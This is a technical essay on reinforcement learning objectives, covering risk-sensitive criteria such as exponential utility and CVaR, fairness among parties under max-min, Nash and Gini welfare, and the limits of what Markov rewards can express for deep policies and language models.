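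Independence and continuity together mean that the score must rank returns by the average of some function f. Let φ(h) be the certain amount that is exactly as good as a coin flip between 0 and h. By the second requirement, the two must remain equally good when the agent already has x:

½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

Differentiating this twice with respect to h and then setting h to 0 gives f″(x) = 4φ″(0) × f′(x). The only solutions are straight lines and exponentials.

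The theorem is about finding the best policy for planners without a stock. Evaluating a given policy is easier. Marthe and colleagues show that a planner can estimate any fixed policy's CVaR by approximating the distribution of returns with N equally likely values, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

### Discounting makes caution fade

Exponential utility no longer has a simple Bellman equation when rewards are discounted. The return from step t onward is scaled by γᵗ, so the agent acts as if its risk parameter were λγᵗ instead of λ. This value shrinks as t grows, so the agent becomes less risk-averse as the run goes on. Marthe and colleagues print the factor as γ⁻ᵗ, which would make the agent more cautious over time.

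Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate this with an example that Jaquette published in 1976. At every second step, the agent chooses between a steady option, which is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, and a risky option, which is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. With γ = 0.5 and λ = −1, the options are worth these certain amounts, measured at the time of each choice:

| Choice | Steady option | Risky option |
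|---|---|---|
| First | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Second | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| Third | 1.36 | 1.88 |
| Far in the future | 1.40 | 2.00 |

The best policy takes the steady option once and the risky option from then on. To follow it, the agent must keep track of time but not of its past returns, which still make no difference. But if it solved the problem again at the second choice with λ = −1, it would pick the steady option, so discounting brings back time inconsistency. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) studies how such policies eventually settle into a fixed rule, as this one does after its first choice.

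Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove that this fading occurs for any smooth utility function that always rises, with the agent's ranking of actions approaching that of a risk-neutral agent. For exponential utility, they also show that an agent loses at most |λ|Δ²D²/8 by ignoring risk after step T, where Δ is the range of the rewards and D is the sum of the discount weights from step T onward. With γ = 0.9, λ = −1 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.18 for T = 20 and 0.003 for T = 40.

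The form of discounting also affects what an agent chooses. In a grid with six possible goals, Moghimi and colleagues compare the usual discount factor with hyperbolic discounting, under which an extra delay matters less the later it comes. Switching to hyperbolic discounting leads a risk-neutral agent to choose a nearer goal and two risk-averse agents to choose more distant ones.

With CVaR, the agent's caution does not fade in the same way, because scaling all returns by γ does not change their ranking. But once the agent is certain to finish above its threshold, it has no shortfall left to avoid, so all actions that keep it there score equally. Designers can prevent this by giving the average return a small weight in the objective.

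Applying exponential utility recursively, at each step, keeps an agent equally cautious throughout a run. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that there is then always an optimal policy that is fixed and deterministic. In Jaquette's example, that policy takes the steady option every time.

*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) develops two learning algorithms for this recursive criterion and proves that both converge. In the paper's example, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives 1 but has a 1% chance of trapping the agent in a state where the reward is −10 at every step. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent values the risky action at 0.92 and the safe one at 0.83, so it chooses the risky one. Under the recursive criterion, the risky action is worth −47.59 and the safe one 0, so the agent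 chooses the safe one.

Thoppe and colleagues also state a theorem that equates the recursive criterion with the exponential utility of the whole discounted return. The theorem is false in general, and its proof moves a power inside an expectation in the wrong direction. In Jaquette's example, the policy that always takes the steady option has a value of 1.40 under the recursion, but its certainty equivalent under the exponential utility is 1.46. The algorithms are still useful, but they optimise a different objective, as is acknowledged in the paper's introduction.

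### One network, several levels of caution

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the threshold method with their network DηN, which predicts the distribution of future returns for each action from the state and the stock. The level τ affects the agent only through its starting stock, so one trained network can act at any level of caution. During training, they drew the starting stock at random so that the network would learn to act from many thresholds.

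The test environment was a 4 × 4 grid. A safe goal in one corner gave a reward of 1 and a risky goal in another gave 3, but to reach the risky goal the agent had to cross a cell that gave a reward of −2 half the time. Thirty independently trained networks each ran 200 times at every level of τ. At low τ the agents went to the safe goal, and as τ rose they went to the risky goal more often.

This is the right pattern, but optimising CVaR can sacrifice a lot of average return. With a discount factor of 0.997, the safe goal returns 0.994, and the risky goal returns either 0.988 or 2.982. At any τ up to 0.5, CVaR is higher for the safe goal, and choosing that goal improves the worst outcome by 0.006 but halves the average return.

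Some runs ended with a return of zero, which is a bad result at any τ. The agent chose its starting threshold by searching over the network's estimates, which were sometimes wrong. When the network predicted no shortfall for any action, all actions tied and the agent moved at random. Meanwhile, dividing by γ at every step made its negative stock more negative, until the agent could no longer earn enough to offset it.

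The Pong experiment was larger, but the aim there was to hit a chosen score, so it is evidence for the stock and not for CVaR. These are the average discounted scores over 12 independently trained networks:

| Target score | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.26 | 1.90 | 0.88 | −0.23 | −1.03 | −2.06 | −3.97 |

The agent came close to every target except 4, perhaps because its training data contained too few games with such high scores. Ávila Pires and colleagues also had to cut the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds because of discounting. After 25 seconds a point counts for only 0.32, and after a minute it would count for 0.07, too little for the agent's actions to matter. Even in these short games, random starting stocks did not provide enough variety. The agent learned to hit its targets only after the researchers rewrote the stocks in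 its recorded games. This let it learn from each game as if it had started with many different targets.

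## Can any reward make an agent prefer a fair lottery?

A reward that depends on the stock can express outcome fairness, and designers can train for CVaR by using a threshold to set the starting stock. Neither method works for fairness in expectation, which can rank a lottery above every outcome it might pick. For example, if the possible returns to A and B are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), a coin flip between the first two gives each party an expected return of 0.5. The minimum expected return is 0 if the agent always favours the same party, and 0.4 if it always chooses the third option.

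No reward can reproduce this ranking. Let V(A) be the expected total reward for always favouring A, and V(B) the same for B. An agent that flips a coin at the start of a run and then follows one of these policies earns, on average,

V(flip) = ½V(A) + ½V(B)

An average cannot be higher than both of the numbers that go into it, so the coin flip can never rank above both policies. This is true however the designers calculate the reward, whether from the whole history, from the stock, or as one score that a person gives to the finished run.

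Designers can partly solve this by adding a coin flip to the environment. Suppose the state shows heads or tails at random, and the agent earns 1 for favouring A on heads or B on tails, and 0 otherwise. Obeying the coin is then the only optimal policy, and it gives each party 0.5. But this reward expresses fairness only in the weaker sense. An agent that does the opposite of what the coin shows is just as fair but earns 0, while one that always favours A earns 0.5. The designers also have to work out the right lottery themselves before they can write the reward.

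### Weights that put the fair policy among the best

If the welfare function is concave, some weighted sum of the parties' rewards always has the fair policy among its best policies. Mixing two policies gives expected returns on the straight line between theirs, so the attainable returns form a convex set. Because the welfare function is concave, the returns with higher welfare than the fair policy's also form a convex set. The two sets cannot overlap, since the fair policy has the highest attainable welfare. A straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two parties, therefore separates them, and its direction gives the weights. The weights are never negative if welfare never falls when a party's return rises.

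In the three-option example, the weights are (½, ½). The coin flip then ties with both extremes and every other mixture of them, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin flip.

Two welfare functions that call for different lotteries can even have the same weights. Suppose the only options are (3, 0) and (0, 1). The minimum is highest if the agent favours A a quarter of the time, which gives (0.75, 0.75). Nash welfare is highest if it favours A half the time, which gives (1.5, 0.5). Both policies need weights of ¼ for A and ¾ for B, because only these make the two options tie. The weights therefore contain no information about how often the agent should favour each party. (B expects less here under Nash welfare than under max-min, but *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* proves that a party never expects less than 1/n of its max-min return, where n is the number of parties.)

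Weighting the parties' rewards is enough when the fair policy lies at a corner of the attainable set, as the compromise would if it were worth 0.6 to each party.

Some algorithms learn a collection of policies and let the user pick one later. They often aim for a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. Siddique, Li and Cao state that such a set always contains a policy with the highest Gini welfare. This is true if the set includes every policy that ties for best, but an algorithm may keep only one deterministic policy for each choice of weights. In the three-option example, it would keep (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each have a Gini welfare of 0.3 under Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It would discard the compromise, which scores 0.4, and leave out the coin flip, which scores 0.5.

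### Max-min as a game

For max-min, the right weights are the solution to a game. The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest possible weighted average, because the average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest number. If the weights w₁, …, wₖ are not negative and add up to 1, then

min over i of Jᵢ(π) = min over w of [w₁J₁(π) + … + wₖJₖ(π)]

Maximising the minimum is therefore a contest between a player who picks the policy to make the weighted sum high and an opponent who picks the weights to make it low. The weighted sum is linear in the weights and in the policy's occupancy measure, and both players choose from convex sets. By the minimax theorem, it then makes no difference to the final score who moves first:

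max over π of min over w = min over w of max over π

On the right-hand side, the policy player faces fixed weights, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In the three-option example, the policy player's best score is as follows:

| Weight on A | Best policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Favour A | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | Favour A | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | Favour A, favour B or any mixture | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | Favour B | 0.7 |

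The opponent does best with equal weights, which limit the score to 0.5, the same as the coin flip's minimum expected return. If only deterministic policies were allowed, the order of moves would matter. The policy player could get at most 0.4 by moving first and choosing the compromise, but would still get 0.5 by moving second.

The same game appears in planning under uncertainty. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent prepares for the worst case within some range of possible environments or rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) connects these models to multi-objective problems in which the weights take their worst values. Grand-Clément also mentions a practical drawback of random policies, which is that it may be hard to explain to practitioners, in medicine for example, why part of the decision depends on a random number generator.

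### Paying the agent to randomise

Park, Byeon and colleagues turn this game into a training method in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first show why solving for the weights is not enough. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses between (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The best weights are again equal, and with γ = 0.9 they give the correct max-min value, 15. But an agent that maximises the weighted sum may always favour A and give B nothing.

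Their remedy is to add a bonus for randomness, equal to α times the entropy of the agent's choice. Entropy is 0 when the choice is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's long-term value under the current weights. In the three-option example with equal weights and α = 0.1, the agent favours each party 42% of the time and compromises 16% of the time. With α = 0.01, it almost never compromises and favours each party about half the time.

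Entropy alone would not produce fairness. If two different actions both gave (1, 0) and one gave (0, 1), an agent with equal weights would choose each action equally often and so favour A two-thirds of the time. The opponent in the game corrects this by shifting weight to B. With α = 0.1, weights of about 0.465 for A and 0.535 for B make the agent favour each party half the time. The entropy bonus makes the agent's choice change gradually with the weights instead of jumping from one extreme to the other, so small changes in the weights can control the lottery.

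The bonus depends on the policy's probabilities and not on what happens in the run, so it does not contradict the proof that no reward can favour a lottery. It does break the independence axiom. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, defends the bonus by arguing that independence applies to the environment's randomness and to lotteries that nature draws over deterministic plans, but not to the agent's own random choices.

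Pitis places other requirements on those choices. How much likelier one action is than another may depend only on the difference between their values, and an action's probability may depend only on how much value the agent would lose if it became unavailable. Better actions must also be more likely, and improving an option must never make the set of options worse. With at least three actions, these requirements lead to exactly the exponential policy and entropy bonus above, with β = 1/α.

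An agent that follows these axioms can value a coin flip above both of its outcomes. With equal weights and β = 10, the flip between A and B scores 0.5 + ln(2)/10 = 0.57, while each outcome scores 0.5. However, a flip between two different actions that both favour A would also score 0.57. The axioms also give no bonus if nature flips the coin, although the parties' expected returns are the same whoever flips it. They justify valuing the freedom to choose rather than equal expected returns.

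### Learning the weights

Park and colleagues' algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights. Raising a party's weight raises the best attainable score in proportion to that party's expected return, so the opponent that sets the weights lowers them for parties that are doing well. The algorithm estimates these effects by altering the weights slightly in several ways, briefly training a copy of the network on each altered set, and fitting a straight line to the resulting scores. It needed about 20 copies to work well.

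Park and colleagues compared it with two versions of deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network in place of a table. One maximised the parties' average reward, and the other aimed for a high minimum within each run. In a maze called Four-Room, the agent could collect one item of type 1 and three of type 2:

| Method | Type 1 collected | Type 2 collected | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min with learned weights | 0.96 | 2.88 | 0.96 |
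| Average reward | 0.76 | 2.56 | 0.76 |
| Minimum within each run | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

This is evidence that the method learns well, but not that it handles conflicts between parties, because there were none. An agent can collect all four items, which is the best result for both types under any positive weights. The average-reward agent missed that result because its training fell short, not because its reward was wrong. Park and colleagues attribute the poor result of the agent trained on the minimum to a lack of early feedback, which is common with that objective.

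Their traffic experiment is a better test. One controller served four roads, and more cars came from the north and south than from the east and west. Returns were negative waiting times, and the worst-off road scored −1,455 with learned weights, −1,837 with the method that tried to maximize the minimum within each run, and −2,397 with the average reward. The standard deviation across the four roads was 175 with learned weights and 937 with the average reward. The learned weights were 0.43 for the north, 0.30 for the south, 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west. When Park and colleagues kept the weights equal and left everything else unchanged, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again, so the learned weights seem to explain the improvement.

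### A different reward in each round

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) extends the game to a much wider class of aims. In a convex Markov decision process, the agent aims to minimise a convex function of the occupancy measure, or equivalently to maximise a concave one. Such aims include maximising any concave welfare function of the parties' expected returns, imitating an expert, and visiting all states equally often.

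The method uses Fenchel duality. A concave curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines that lie on or above it, and the same holds for concave functions of many variables, with linear functions in place of lines. A linear function of the occupancy measure is an ordinary expected return plus a constant, so the opponent can pick one of these functions in each round and give the agent the corresponding reward. Any standard algorithm can then train the agent on that reward.

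The claim in the paper's title is true only if the reward can change from round to round. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some convex aims, no single Markov reward has exactly the right set of optimal policies, because every such reward has a deterministic optimal policy. The solution to the game is the average of the policies from all the rounds. The designers can use it by storing the policies and picking one at random at the start of each run.

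Suppose the objective is the minimum of the two parties' returns, and the opponent always puts all the weight on the party with the lower average so far. The agent then alternates between favouring A and favouring B. Each policy, including the last, gives one party 0, but their average return approaches (0.5, 0.5).

This simple opponent can also fail. If the compromise is worth (0.6, 0.6) and the opponent always breaks ties by putting all the weight on one party, the agent keeps switching between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never tries the compromise. An opponent that shifts the weights gradually avoids this, because the compromise is the agent's best response when the weights are nearly equal. Zahavy and colleagues cover both kinds of opponent, but their guarantee for the abrupt kind depends on extra conditions. When both players learn well enough, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where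 K is the number of rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

The agent can make a single update per round instead of solving each round completely. The amount of experience it needs for an error of ε then grows as 1/ε² rather than 1/ε³. Both results assume that the opponent has exact figures for how often the policies visit each state, which in practice it has to estimate.

### Weights from the slope of welfare

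Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases its expected return. They can be adapted to welfare by the chain rule. If θ stands for the parameters, then

∇W = (∂W/∂J₁) × ∇J₁ + … + (∂W/∂Jₖ) × ∇Jₖ

where ∇ is the direction of steepest increase in θ. Each update is therefore the same as for a weighted sum, with each weight equal to the extra welfare from a small increase in that party's expected return.

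Suppose the agent favours A with probability p and B otherwise, and the designers maximise the sum of the logarithms of the expected returns, which ranks policies as Nash welfare does. Each update then weights A's return by 1/p and B's by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.8 the weights are 1.25 and 5, so the update makes the agent favour B more often. At p = 0.5 they are equal, so the agent keeps flipping a fair coin. A fixed reward with equal weights would also leave p unchanged at 0.5, but it would do the same at 0.8.

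Siddique, Weng and Zimmer applied this method to Gini welfare in 2020. The slopes of Gini welfare are its weights, so the party with the lowest current expected return gets the largest slope. In the coin-flip example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the update favours B with constant strength while A is ahead and reverses once B is ahead. With a fixed step size, p keeps crossing 0.5 instead of settling there, but smaller steps keep it closer.

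They adapted deep Q-learning and two policy gradient algorithms, A2C and PPO, and tested them on three tasks: managing otters and abalone, controlling traffic lights, and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers in a data centre. They averaged results over 50 training runs for the first two tasks and 20 for the third. In every comparison, the Gini version of an algorithm achieved higher Gini welfare than the original. On the traffic task, the original algorithms had shorter average waits, but the difference was limited, and the Gini version of PPO achieved the highest Gini welfare.

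The experiments are less informative about the value of lotteries. The Gini version of deep Q-learning learns deterministic policies, and it did well with the two species but worse than the policy gradient methods in traffic. The researchers suggest that random policies may help in traffic because the controller does not see everything relevant. But the algorithms also differ in other ways, including that the Q-learning version optimises the average of welfare, which is a lower bound on the intended objective, the welfare of the averages. For the coin flip, that bound is 0.3, while the true Gini welfare is 0.5.

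Siddique, Li and Cao's method with random choices, which achieved the highest welfare in their experiments, has the same problem. The printed update multiplies each action's returns by the action's probability, applies Gini welfare to each product and adds up the results. Multiplying all returns by a probability multiplies Gini welfare by the same amount, so the sum is the probability-weighted average of the actions' welfare. The coin flip therefore gets 0.3, the same as always favouring A. The method's success must therefore come from something other than valuing the lottery correctly.

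*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* bounds the regret of an agent that starts without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Regret is the total welfare the agent loses over T runs compared with always using the fairest policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret for the minimum and Gini welfare grows no faster than H²S√(AT) for runs of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions, so the average loss per run shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

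For Nash welfare, the bound is nH^(n+1)S√(AT), which grows exponentially with the number of parties n. The exponential growth comes from the scale of the score, because the paper measures Nash welfare by the product of the returns, which can be as large as Hⁿ. As a share of the highest possible score for each measure, the bound for Nash welfare is only n times the bound for the minimum.

### Why single actions cannot be fair or unfair

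Ordinary planning methods can fail even on the coin flip. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every step of an endless run. The paper applies policy iteration, which repeatedly looks for the best action now, assuming the agent will follow its old policy afterwards.

With γ = 0.9, always favouring A gives returns of (10, 0). Favouring B now and A from then on gives (9, 1), which raises the minimum from 0 to 1. Policy iteration therefore switches to favouring B, but at every step rather than just the first, so the returns become (0, 10). In the next round it switches back to A, and it never reaches the fair coin toss. This happens for any γ of at least 0.5.

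Exploration is also harder. If the parties take turns controlling the agent, it might never learn about the best compromise. Suppose a third action gives (2/3, 2/3). Neither party has much reason to try it, since each has an action that gives it 1.

The right lottery can also depend on how the run began. In another example, A receives one unit before the repeated choice starts. With γ = 0.9, the agent should then favour A with probability 0.444 and B with probability 0.556, which gives both parties 5. If B received the early unit, the probabilities should be reversed. The agent faces the same state and actions in both cases.

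Cousins and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge whether a single action is fair in isolation, so counting an agent's mistakes is not a useful measure of how fast it learns. Their alternative standard requires the agent, at each step, either to announce that it is exploring or to output a complete policy whose welfare is close to the best possible. The agent may explore only a limited number of times, even if an adversary moves it to another state or changes the welfare function. Their algorithm, E4, meets this standard.

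The effect of the starting point shrinks as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, the probabilities in the example are 0.495 and 0.505. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer prove a related result for agents that maximise the Gini welfare of long-run average rewards: if the agent can always get from any lasting part of the environment to any other, one policy is fair from every starting state. In their traffic experiment, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 made little difference.

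### How many runs does a lottery need?

Expected returns describe an average over infinitely many runs, but real parties experience only a few. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) study what happens when designers optimise the infinite average but use the policy for only n runs. The difference does not matter for an ordinary reward, but for a curved objective they prove that the loss is at most proportional to 1/√n. They write the underlying inequality for convex functions. It reverses for a concave welfare function, so the infinite average overstates how well a policy will do in practice.

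Suppose the agent flips a new coin between favouring A and favouring B in each run, and the same two parties take part every time. This table shows the lower of their two average returns, averaged over all the ways the coins could land:

| Number of runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip in each run | 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Compromise in each run | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

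The flip overtakes the compromise only at 16 runs, where it scores 0.402. With one run, this measure is outcome fairness, and it approaches fairness in expectation as the number of runs grows. The two kinds of fairness are therefore the ends of a scale, and the number of runs the parties share determines which one is closer to what they experience.

Memory can replace the lottery when runs are few. In one of Mutti and colleagues' experiments, an agent had six steps in which to visit three states equally often. The best policy for a single run used a record of where the agent had been and succeeded every time. The best policy for the average over infinitely many runs chose at random and sometimes visited the states unevenly. Mutti and colleagues use the agent's whole history as the state, which makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the run, but the stock is enough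 for welfare functions.

An agent that carries the stock over between runs can favour A in one run and B in the next, so each party averages 0.5 after two runs. If every run serves different people, alternating does not help, and the agent can give A and B equal expected returns above 0.4 only by using a lottery.

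## Which assumptions of the impossibility results fail for deep policies?

Skalse and Abate prove their theorems for an idealised setting that people who train neural networks rarely work in. A deep policy is a neural network that maps the agent's observations to a probability for each action. Training one can depart from the theorems' setting in seven ways, only some of which let a reward express more.

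| What the results assume | What happens with deep policies | Effect on what a reward can express |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current state counts | Many networks read the history | Large gain for outcome fairness and caution if the reward reads the history too, none for fairness in expectation |
| One reward must work in every environment | Training uses one environment or a fixed collection | Gain, sometimes at a cost in transfer |
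| Runs are endless and discounted | Many runs end, often without discounting | Small gain |
| The reward must rank every policy | Training passes through only some policies | Gain only if those policies happen to be easy to rank |
| Achievable expected returns form a convex set | Small or deterministic networks can break this | Positive weights miss more fair policies |
| The reward stays fixed | Training can recompute it | Fairness in expectation becomes learnable |
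| Rewards come step by step | Some methods need only one score per run | Outcome fairness needs no split into steps |

### Policies that read the history

In Theorem 1, the policies being ranked depend only on the current state, but many deep policies also depend on earlier steps. A recurrent network carries a summary of the past from step to step. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, takes the past steps directly as input, up to a maximum length.

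Giving the policy memory does not let a Markov reward express more, because the policy's expected return is still linear in its occupancy measure. A weighted sum therefore gives a transformer no extra reward for making up for B's earlier losses, even if its input includes them. The reward can express outcome fairness only if it also depends on the history.

Neither the policy nor the reward needs much of that history. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) proves that, in runs of fixed length, a policy that sees only the state, the step number and the return so far can match the return distribution of any policy that uses the full history. The new policy averages the old policy's action probabilities over all histories that lead to the same state, step and return so far. The lemma covers a single return, but the same averaging works for a vector with one return per party.

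Without discounting, the stock is easy to remember, because each step adds the latest rewards to it. A linear recurrent network, whose memory is a weighted sum of its old memory and its new input, can do this exactly. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) tests such a memory on a robot that defends an air-hockey goal and temporarily loses track of the puck. When tracking was lost for 400 milliseconds, the linear network's save rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the rate for the network it had learned to imitate. Its save rate was also 0.5 points higher than a standard non-linear network's, with 88% fewer parameters in the memory.

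The paper predicts that linear memory will fail when the hidden object can change its behaviour while out of sight. The experiment did not test fairness, but it suggests that a small memory is enough to track parties whose rewards the agent observes. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) notes that the computation a transformer needs grows at least with the square of its memory's length, so reading ten times as much history takes about a hundred times as much computation. Designers can avoid this by giving the network the stock as an input.

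### Text generation is a tree

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each action as adding a token to the end. Each state therefore has only one possible history.

This fits the exception that Skalse and Abate make to Theorem 2. In a tree-shaped environment, each action leads along a new branch, and a run ends at a leaf, where the agent stays and receives no further reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) likewise describes finished responses as states that the model never leaves.

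In a tree, a Markov reward can add up to any function of the return, because each state records everything that has happened. The earlier example had γ = 0.9 and two rounds, each with a good step (worth 1) or a bad step (worth 0). There, a good second step had to earn the same reward whatever came first. In a tree, a good first step and a bad first step lead to different states, so a good second step can earn 0.42 after a good step and 1.05 after a bad one, which gives the right totals.

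An agent that never visits a state twice can still face the old obstacle if different pasts lead to the same state. Grand-Clément describes a standard model of fixed-length runs in which each period has its own copy of every state, so no state recurs. But two different first steps can still lead to the same second-period state. By the same reasoning, a language model that uses tools or talks with a person moves through a tree as long as it keeps the whole transcript. If software shortens or summarises the older text, different pasts can end in the same state.

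Samineni and colleagues go further and treat the whole response as a single decision, since the model receives its reward only at the end. In this view, training is a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a situation, acts once and gets a score. Any score for a finished response is then a Markov reward, so a designer can apply a concave function to the result or take the minimum over several parties.

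Theorem 1 has no exception for trees, so a Markov reward still generally cannot express the minimum of the parties' expected returns.

### One environment at a time

Theorem 2 in effect assumes that the reward must work in every environment, but training uses one environment or a fixed collection of them. Skalse and Abate object that a tailored reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment. This is a minor problem for text, because designers know in advance how the state changes. They also object that such a reward does not transfer, but whether it does depends on how the designers write it.

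Suppose A always receives one unit, and the agent then gives a second unit to A or B. A reward of 1 for serving B and 0 for serving A ranks every policy by the average of the smaller party's total. But in a new environment where B receives the first unit, the same reward makes the agent serve B again and leave A with nothing. This reward fails to transfer because it is correct only when A receives the first unit. A reward calculated from the parties' totals, as the change in the smaller one, works in both environments.

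Some aims do not transfer between environments, even if the reward depends on the full history. Suppose a delivery van must never enter a place from which it cannot reach B before its battery runs out. Skalse and Abate call such aims modal, because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. They prove that a Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of any modal aim in a given environment, but that no single reward can do so in all environments unless the aim is trivial. In a familiar town, the designers can list the forbidden places and penalise the van for entering them. After a road closes, the list is wrong, and the closure does not appear in the van's record of past deliveries.

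Skalse and Abate suggest that the agent could learn a second skill, in this case reaching B, alongside its main task. The reward would then depend on how well the agent expects it could reach B from its current state. They outline the method and leave testing it to future work.

### Runs that end

Theorem 2 also assumes endless runs with a discount factor γ of at least 0.5, but many games, deliveries and conversations end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that designers commonly set γ to 1 for language models because responses have a finite length. *Hista and Numca* (2026) also sets γ to 1 and gives a reward only at the end.

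Short runs leave some freedom in choosing the reward that endless runs do not. Suppose a run has two steps, each worth 0, 0.4 or 1. The possible totals are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1.4 and 2. If the middle value is 0.3 instead, the totals become 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1, 1.3 and 2. Both rewards put the runs in the same order, although neither is an affine transformation of the other. Longer runs reduce this freedom. With three steps, a run that earns the middle value every time totals more than a run with a single step worth 1 and two worth 0 if the middle value is 0.4, but less if it is 0.3.

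This doesn't help a cautious designer, because two rounds of the same choice rule out every strictly concave function. Letting the reward depend on the stock helps more, because without discounting such a reward can express any welfare function with finite values.

### The policies that training meets

Theorem 1 requires a reward to rank every policy, but training visits only a small subset. If that subset contained only deterministic policies, ranking them would be much easier. For example, with the options (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), a reward of 1 for (0.4, 0.4) and 0 for the other two gives the same ranking as the minimum.

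But a network in training usually starts with similar probabilities for all actions and shifts them gradually. Suppose it chooses the compromise with probability c and splits the rest evenly between the extremes. Each party then has an expected return of

0.5 × (1 − c) + 0.4 × c = 0.5 − 0.1c

As training raises c from 1/3 to 1, the expected reward rises from 0.33 to 1, but the lower of the parties' expected returns falls from 0.467 to 0.4. The reward therefore ranks these policies in reverse order for fairness in expectation, but correctly for outcome fairness, because the average minimum return, 0.4c, rises with c.

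The example supports Skalse and Abate's reply that a full ranking of policies matters more when training is imperfect, because the misranked policies are the ones encountered during training.

However, their argument does not show that one reward must rank all policies. Training changes the policy in small steps, so at each step the reward only has to rank similar policies correctly. While B is clearly worse off than A, B's reward alone ranks all nearby policies as the minimum does. The difficulty comes when the parties become equally well off, and designers can respond by changing the reward. The loss from a misranking may also be small, as in this example, where the agent ends up with 0.4 for each party instead of 0.5. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent could lose in general if designers approximate a non-linear aim with a Markov reward.

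### When weights miss the fair policy

If every stochastic policy is available, the achievable expected returns form a convex set. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this set is a polytope for undiscounted runs of fixed length too, and that every Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes a weighted sum of the returns for some positive weights. This can fail if only deterministic policies are available, as it does for the compromise (0.4, 0.4).

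*Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) warns that it may be too strong in practice to assume that all stochastic policies are available. Standard deep Q-learning, for example, produces a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Other methods allow random choices but tend to remove them during training. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common way to train language models, which pushes a model towards a narrow set of likely responses, so further samples are often near-duplicates.

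A network that chooses at random can still break convexity if it is too limited. Suppose an agent goes left or right twice. A receives 1 after two lefts, B receives 1 after two rights, and otherwise nobody receives anything. The state records the first choice, but the network cannot make use of it, so it goes left with the same probability p both times. The expected returns are

(p², (1 − p)²)

The fairest policy has p = 0.5 and gives each party 0.25. No positive weights make it optimal, because a positively weighted sum of these squares is always highest at p = 0 or p = 1. A more capable network could make the first choice at random with equal odds and then repeat it, which would give each party 0.5.

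The limited network also makes max-min expressible. With weights of −1 and −1, the expected reward is −p² − (1 − p)². Both this and the minimum rise as p approaches 0.5 from either side, so they rank all the network's policies alike. But this reward penalises the agent for helping anyone, and it works only because the network cannot avoid sometimes helping someone. If the designers later replaced the network with a more capable one, the agent would learn to go left and then right every time, leaving both parties with nothing.

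We have to infer how often real networks are limited in this way, but algorithms must allow for it. The method in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) first calculates an improved policy without regard to what the network can represent, then looks for the closest policy that the network can represent. If the improved policy is a mixture outside the network's range, the second step can lose it.

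Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation as an alternative to a weighted sum. It measures how far each party's expected return falls short of the best that party could get, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest result. With weights of 0.5 in the three-option example, and ignoring a tiny constant in the definition, each extreme scores 0.5, the compromise 0.3 and the coin flip 0.25. The method therefore selects the compromise if the agent must be deterministic and the coin flip if it can randomise. This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the score depends on expected returns and is not a reward for single steps. Qiu and colleagues' algorithms find only stochastic policies, and they leave the deterministic case open.

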